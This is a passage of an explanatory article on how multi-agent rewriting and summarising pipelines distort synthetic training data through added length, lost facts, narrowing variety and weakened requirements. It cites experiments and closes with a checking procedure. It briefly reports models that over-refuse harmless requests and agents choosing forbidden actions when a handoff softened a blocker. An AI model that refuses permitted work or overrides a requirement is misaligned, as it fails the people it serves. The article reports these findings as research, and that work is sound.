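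Removing duplicates also often shifts the data toward longer answers, because short answers to a question are more likely to be identical than long ones. For example, it reduces twenty copies of "2 hours 25 minutes" to one but keeps all twenty explanations that are worded differently.

A stricter filter doesn't necessarily produce better data. Borchers and colleagues removed the 4% of generated answers that GPT-4o graded differently from what it had been asked to write. The best AUC was 0.766 with the filter and 0.774 without it. In the samples they checked, all the mismatched answers were meant to be good, so the filter also changed the balance between good and bad examples.

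A developer can find these effects by comparing the examples a filter keeps with those it rejects for the same prompt. If the rejected examples are mostly long, reading a few dozen will show whether they were wrong or just unfinished. The developer can then raise the token limit, or keep a fixed number of correct examples from each range of lengths, and retrain the small model to see whether the change helped.

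## What happens to text passed from agent to agent before training

One agent might draft an answer to "Explain how to read a railway timetable", a second might revise the draft to sound friendlier, and a third might summarise the revision for the training set. An agent that sees only the previous version can't reliably restore what an earlier agent left out.

Suppose the developer records the length of each version and counts how many of five required facts it contains:

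| Version | Tokens | Tokens of greeting and restatement | Required facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| Revision | 150 | 50 | 5 |
| Summary | 100 | 40 | 3 |

The summary is as long as the draft, so comparing their lengths wouldn't reveal a problem. But the revision added framing, such as a greeting and a closing recap, and the summary kept most of it while dropping two facts, perhaps including the symbol for trains that don't run on Saturdays. Deleting the greeting wouldn't restore those facts, so padding and missing facts need separate checks.

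Added length and lost facts can both build up over several passes. If each pass adds 10% to the length and has a 95% chance of keeping each fact, a 200-token text with ten facts will have on average 322 tokens and 7.7 facts after five passes. That is about 42 tokens per fact instead of 20, and the chance that all ten facts survive is only 8%. Real chains of agents don't change text this steadily.

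*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (Kumarage, Mehrabi et al., 2025) describes a real pipeline of this kind, which writes examples of reasoning about safety policies. One model call identifies what the user wants, and another writes initial reasoning and a response. Two agents then take turns correcting and adding to the reasoning until they agree or run out of rounds. Joining the thoughts from every round can cause repetition, so a final agent removes redundant thoughts, along with misleading ones.

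Summaries can also serve as context for a model that rewrites training text. In *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (2026), GPT-4.1 rewrote customer-service answers for a training set using the original answer, the customer's question and a summary of the conversation. If the summary omitted something the customer had said, the rewritten answer might not account for it.

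### How repeated rewriting changes length and tone

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts along chains of 50 calls to the same model. Each call received only the previous version and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. They ran five chains for each combination of text, instruction and model, and measured length, positivity, toxicity and reading difficulty at every step.

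Repeatedly rewritten texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B but longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral 8x7B. A developer who changes the rewriting model may therefore change the length of the training data, even if the prompt stays the same.

To describe where a chain is heading, Perez and colleagues fitted a line that predicts a property of the final text from the same property of the original. With $x$ for the original length and $y$ for the final length, the line is $y = I + sx$. If $s$ is between −1 and 1, running the chain again and again brings every text towards the length

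$$l=\frac{I}{1-s}.$$

They call this value an attractor. The closer $s$ is to zero, the stronger the attraction.

Suppose $I$ is 600 characters and $s$ is 0.25, so the attractor is 800 characters. In one chain, a 200-character text grows to 650 characters and a 1,400-character text shrinks to 950. Their average length is 800 characters both before and after, even though the first text more than triples in length and the second loses about a third.

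The fitted lines implied an attractor for every property, model and instruction, but any slope between −1 and 1 implies one, so the differences in strength are more informative. Attraction was strongest when the model continued the text and weakest when it rephrased, and it was stronger for toxicity than for length. A model revising a text under a narrow instruction should therefore change it less than one given an open-ended instruction.

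The first rewrite also poorly predicted later ones. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's at the first step, but after nine steps Llama's was much less toxic. A developer who tested only one rewrite could therefore choose the wrong model for a longer chain.

Few data pipelines have 50 steps, so evidence about the first steps is more useful. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, for most models, similarity to the original dropped at the first paraphrase and changed little afterwards, as the text settled into alternating between two forms. Checking the first paraphrase may therefore matter more than avoiding a fifth.

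Other changes continue to build up. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) had models rewrite texts five times in a row and used a language model to judge whether each version expressed more or less certainty than its source. In every condition, the texts expressed more certainty after five rewrites than after one. Such a change might involve replacing only one word, so it would barely affect length. A model trained on the rewritten texts could plausibly learn to sound more confident than the evidence allows.

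### Facts can change while length stays the same

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested longer texts by translating them from English into another language and back, up to 100 times. They used 450 passages of 100 to 200 words from books, film scripts and news. After each round, they split the new version into separate claims and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check them against the original.

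In the original version of one news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, a bus had been fined $50,000. After 100 rounds, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock that caused an explosion. The first and last versions are both 25 words long, so there would be no difference between them in a log of text length.

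The amount of distortion depended on the language and the model. On news articles, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy score fell about 4.5 times as steeply through Thai as through French, and Mistral 7B lost accuracy faster than Llama in both languages. A chain that alternated between the two models did slightly worse than either model alone through French, and its result was between theirs through Thai. More restrictive prompts and temperature control reduced the distortion but did not prevent it.

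Translation probably does more damage than light editing in one language, and 100 rounds is extreme. The accuracy measure checks only whether the claims in the new text agree with the source, so a summary that omits half the facts can still get a perfect score. To detect omissions, a developer also has to list the facts in the source and look for each one in the new version.

### When temperature adds variety and when it removes it

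Developers sometimes rewrite examples to make a training set more varied. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, tested whether repeated rewriting adds variety. They took the first sentence of each of 450 documents and had four models rephrase it 50 times. Each call received only the latest version, which is what "Markovian" means here.

When the models always picked the most likely token, the chains quickly fell into loops. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Llama 3.1 8B alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue", and never returned to the original "we". Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 produced far more distinct sentences. That count includes trivial variants, so it doesn't measure how much a model could learn from the sentences.

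The number of distinct sentences in one chain also doesn't measure the variety of a whole training set. Suppose a rewriter at low temperature leaves sentences A and B unchanged. At a higher temperature, it turns A into B 5% of the time and B into A 40% of the time on each pass. After enough passes, any batch approaches 89% A and 11% B. A batch that started with only A gains variety, but one that started with equal numbers of A and B loses it.

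Geng and colleagues explain that repeated rewriting can raise or lower entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over sentences, depending on the starting sentences and the probabilities of moving from one to another. The telephone-game experiments suggest that texts can lose variety in practice. Raising the temperature of Llama 3 8B strengthened the attraction when the model rephrased a text or took inspiration from it, but not when it continued the text. Texts can therefore become more alike in other ways even when their wording is more random.

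Geng and colleagues also give a rule from information theory that limits what later rewriting can repair. Let $p$ and $q$ be the distributions of texts that descend from two different sources, and let $p'$ and $q'$ be the same two distributions after one more rewrite. Then

$$D(p', q') \le D(p, q),$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. Another rewrite can't make the descendants of two sources easier to tell apart. If one timetable has a Saturday exception and another doesn't, and their summaries are now identical, an agent that sees only the summary can't know which timetable had the exception. It needs the source.

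### Notes written from notes

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) measured how much access to the source helps. The experiment used 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one world, an agent had to set two dials to match two lamps and then press buttons in the right order and in time. Each agent got one attempt, called a life, and scored from 0 to 5 for how far it got. Each life started from a different situation, so a successor could reuse the rules but not a sequence of moves.

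In the basic chain, eight agents played one life each. Each agent received a note of at most 300 characters from the previous agent, then wrote a new one based on that note and its own life. Liu had confirmed that 300 characters were enough to state the rules of every world, and that agents given such a statement nearly always succeeded.

Three other arrangements show where the loss occurs. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores over the last four lives on the ten worlds where its basic chain lost the most.

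| Arrangement | What the writer of each note sees | What the next player receives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes from notes | The previous note and one life | 300 characters | 1.65 |
| Notes from the record | The previous note and the record of every life so far | 300 characters | 3.47 |
| No notes | – | The record of every earlier life | 4.29 |
| One agent plays all eight lives | – | Its whole history | 4.24 |

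The basic chain scored 2.59 points lower than the single agent. Writing each note from the full record recovered 1.82 of those points, or 70%, at the same 300-character limit. Changing agents had almost no effect on the score, since a new agent with the full record did as well as one that had played every life. The recovery was 82% for GPT-6 Astra but only 40% for GPT-5.6 Terra, which was a weaker summariser.

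These percentages come from the ten worlds with the largest losses for each model. Some of those losses were probably bad luck that a new run wouldn't repeat, which would exaggerate the recovery. Across all 56 worlds, writing from the record recovered 0.39 points of GPT-6.1 Sol's average 0.64-point loss, or about 61%. This effect is smaller, but it doesn't depend on how the worlds were selected.

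Better instructions helped little. Asking GPT-6.1 Sol to revise the inherited note raised its score only to 1.98, and asking it to list what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open gave a score of 1.57. Raising the limit to 1,500 characters gave 3.83, probably because the longer notes had room for observations not yet explained. A short note written from the record was therefore nearly as useful as an ordinary note five times as long.

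Liu recommends keeping the record outside the working context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. He notes that this requires only storage, but the writer also has to read the record. If every life produces a record of the same length, eight writers who each read everything so far will read 36 records in total, compared with eight in the basic chain. The shorter notes save tokens later, but the developer should count this extra reading too.

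The worlds also differ from most data pipelines because agents had to work out rules that no single life revealed, whereas the facts in a timetable are written out. In the 13 worlds that GPT-6.1 Sol could solve within two lives, the chain lost only 0.03 points. The experiment is therefore most relevant to agents that summarise a long investigation or conversation in stages, and least relevant to those that copy-edit a short answer.

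Splitting a long task between agents can still be worthwhile. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models the choice as a trade-off between errors caused by a growing context and errors caused by handoffs. In its illustrative example, a single agent's failure rate rises from about 1% on early transactions in a ledger to 19% on the hundredth, while each handoff has about a 2% chance of failure. From measurements on a real ledger task, Anchan and Sen predicted that splitting would start to help at ten steps. It did help at 20, 50 and 100 steps, but they didn't test tasks shorter than 20 steps.

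### How requirements turn into suggestions

A summary can include a requirement but make it sound optional. Suppose the timetable draft states that passengers "must book" a bicycle space before boarding, and a later version changes this to "may wish to book". A passenger who follows the later version could arrive without a reservation.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of change in simulated office tasks. A reviewer first identified a requirement that blocked an action, such as a missing security approval for sending a document. Another model call then wrote a handoff, and a separate agent used it to choose an action. The experiment covered 1,296 cases with six model configurations, and the reviewer identified the blocker correctly in every case.

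When the handoff passed on the blocker directly, it was never lost. When the handoff passed on the unresolved approval without naming who was responsible, the requirement was weakened in 76.7% of cases, and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. Simulating several rounds of compression weakened the requirement in 97.2% of cases but led to a forbidden action in only 31.9%.

The 97.2% comes from a simulation of repeated handoffs, in which a single model call wrote both the stages and the final handoff. The framing and format changed along with the number of stages, and several conditions included pressure to proceed, such as a deadline. The rates show that requirements can weaken easily, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens in an ordinary data pipeline.

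Sun and colleagues repaired 64 damaged handoffs by adding four fixed fields to each: whether the action must stop, what condition remains unmet, who can resolve it, and what to do meanwhile. Agents then recognised the blocker in 99.2% of runs instead of 6.2%, and the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. The fields contained correct information from the source, so the test shows that agents will use such fields but leaves open whether a summariser would reliably fill them in correctly.

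Telling the agent to check for authorisation also reduced forbidden actions, to 1.6%, but left the damaged handoffs unchanged. That may be enough when the developer only cares about the action, but it isn't enough for training data, because a model may learn to imitate the text of the handoff.

### Why asking for brevity isn't enough

A developer who notices text growing might tell every agent to be brief. *What Should Agents Say?* (Huang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) compared five kinds of message between agents built on Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Agents passed on either their full output, a naturally short output, only a conclusion, a brief summary, or only the piece of work the next agent needed, such as a plan.

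They tested two arrangements. In one, two agents each had half the evidence for a question and had to exchange it. In the other, a planner, a critic and a reviser prepared the work for a final solver. Passing on the full output used many tokens and rarely gave the best results, but no type of shorter message was best in every case. Conclusions were fairly useful to the solver, whose role was clear, but much less useful to an agent that still needed its partner's evidence.

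The naturally short outputs did well in the exchange of evidence and badly in the sequence of four agents. Huang and colleagues obtained these outputs by turning off the models' extended reasoning, so worse plans may explain the bad result as much as missing information does. The conclusion-only messages are better evidence about the effect of missing information, because the agents could reason as usual before the system removed everything but their conclusions.

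Short messages could also make conversations longer. When agents that had to exchange evidence passed on only their work product, they used about three times as many tokens because they took more turns to finish. Huang and colleagues suggest that the messages lacked the cues agents use to decide when to stop. As with the command outputs that GitHub shortened too much, cutting one message could increase the number of tokens used for the whole task.

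Their alternative, PACT, gives each message three fields: the action taken or needed next, the evidence or state that supports it, and the result. With the 32-billion-parameter model, PACT scored 61.5 on HotpotQA using 4,821 tokens per question. Agents that exchanged unrestricted messages scored 50.1 using 8,857, and a debate between several agents scored 60.3 using 12,258. Across the systems and model sizes in the comparison, PACT used 38.7% fewer tokens on average.

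Unlike a general request for brevity, the fields specify what a short message has to preserve. A data pipeline needs different fields, because a reader of the finished explanation doesn't need to know which agent acts next. For the timetable, the fields could list the required facts and exceptions and where each appears in the source.

### What happens to the trained model

Kumarage and colleagues compared models trained on text from several agents with models trained on text from a single model call. The models trained on single-call text gave similarly safe responses but refused far more harmless requests, so extra deliberation can improve training data. However, the two datasets differed in both the amount of reasoning and the number of handoffs, and only the multi-agent text had a final agent to remove repetition, so the comparison can't show which of these differences helped.

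*SAGE* (2026), unrelated to the reasoning method of the same name described earlier, comes closer to varying the number of revisions. It generates questions that require several searches and revises them using feedback from attempts to answer them. With 20,000 examples in each training set, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned more as the number of feedback rounds rose from zero to two. A third round made the questions harder but gave no further improvement. But each round brought in new information from the search attempts, so these results don't show what happens when agents only rewrite one another's text.

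Other results suggest that extra passes soon stop helping. In *OptMATH* (2025), which generates optimisation problems, 61.56% of a sample passed the filter after one round of self-criticism and revision, a higher share than with no revision. Further rounds gave no steady improvement. *Improving Model Alignment Through Collective Intelligence of Open-Source LLMS* (2025) passes each response through two layers of models and reports that two were enough to produce good fine-tuning data. A higher filter pass rate is weaker evidence than a better trained model, though, because a filter may not detect that a revision dropped facts.

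Even one round of rewriting doesn't always improve training text. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) continued the pretraining of language models on Portuguese text. A 1.1-billion-parameter model did about as well when trained on unmodified low-quality text as on high-quality text that another model had rewritten. The rewritten sets also contained more unique tokens, which makes any benefit from rewriting harder to isolate.

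None of these experiments varies only the number of handoffs, so the effect of handoffs on the trained model is an inference. The inference is reasonable because fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate its examples. If most examples open with a greeting, the model will probably learn to open with one, and if summaries routinely turn requirements into suggestions, it may learn to do that too. But nobody has shown how many handoffs it takes to make a measurable difference. The growth in length over repeated rounds of DPO, described earlier, is separate evidence because the model itself changed between rounds.

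### A procedure for checking a pipeline

A developer can catch most of these faults before training, and then test whether the remaining handoffs do any harm:

1. Keep the source record with every example, and give it to each agent that revises or summarises. If it is too long, give the agent the relevant passages and a way to look up the rest.
2. Put required facts in fixed fields, along with any exceptions, requirements and uncertainty. Check these fields against the source before using them, since every later agent will rely on them.
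3. Compare each version with the source. Look for missing facts as well as unsupported claims, and check words such as "must", "may" and "not".
4. Log the length of each version, and keep the figures for individual examples as well as the average. Read a sample of those that grew or shrank most.
5. Train a control model on single-pass text, which one agent writes directly from the same source.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss losses that accumulate. If every version keeps 95% of the facts in the one before, each would pass a test that requires 90%, yet the fifth would contain only about 77% of the original facts. If each version were compared with the source instead, the third would fail the test, with about 86% of the facts remaining.

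A developer can use the length log to find which agent to change. If revisions add 50 tokens without adding facts, the developer can tell the reviser to leave out greetings and recaps, or remove the revision step. If summaries lose facts, a higher token limit may help, but it is better to try giving the summariser the source first. The fixed fields add some tokens to the intermediate messages but can be left out of the finished example.

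The single-pass control shows whether the whole pipeline is worth running, but it doesn't separate the effect of the handoffs from that of the extra revision. To separate them, the developer needs another training set in which the same agents make the same number of passes and every agent can see the source. If the model trained on this set does better than the one trained on the ordinary pipeline's output, loss of access to the source is the likely cause. If all three models perform equally well, the extra passes only add computation.

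To measure the effect of the number of handoffs, the developer can make training sets from text rewritten once, twice and four times, using the same rewriting model, instruction and temperature. Each comparison needs several seeds and should be run first with equal numbers of examples, then with equal numbers of tokens. The tests should measure the length of the trained model's answers and its accuracy on facts, exceptions and requirements like those in the sources.
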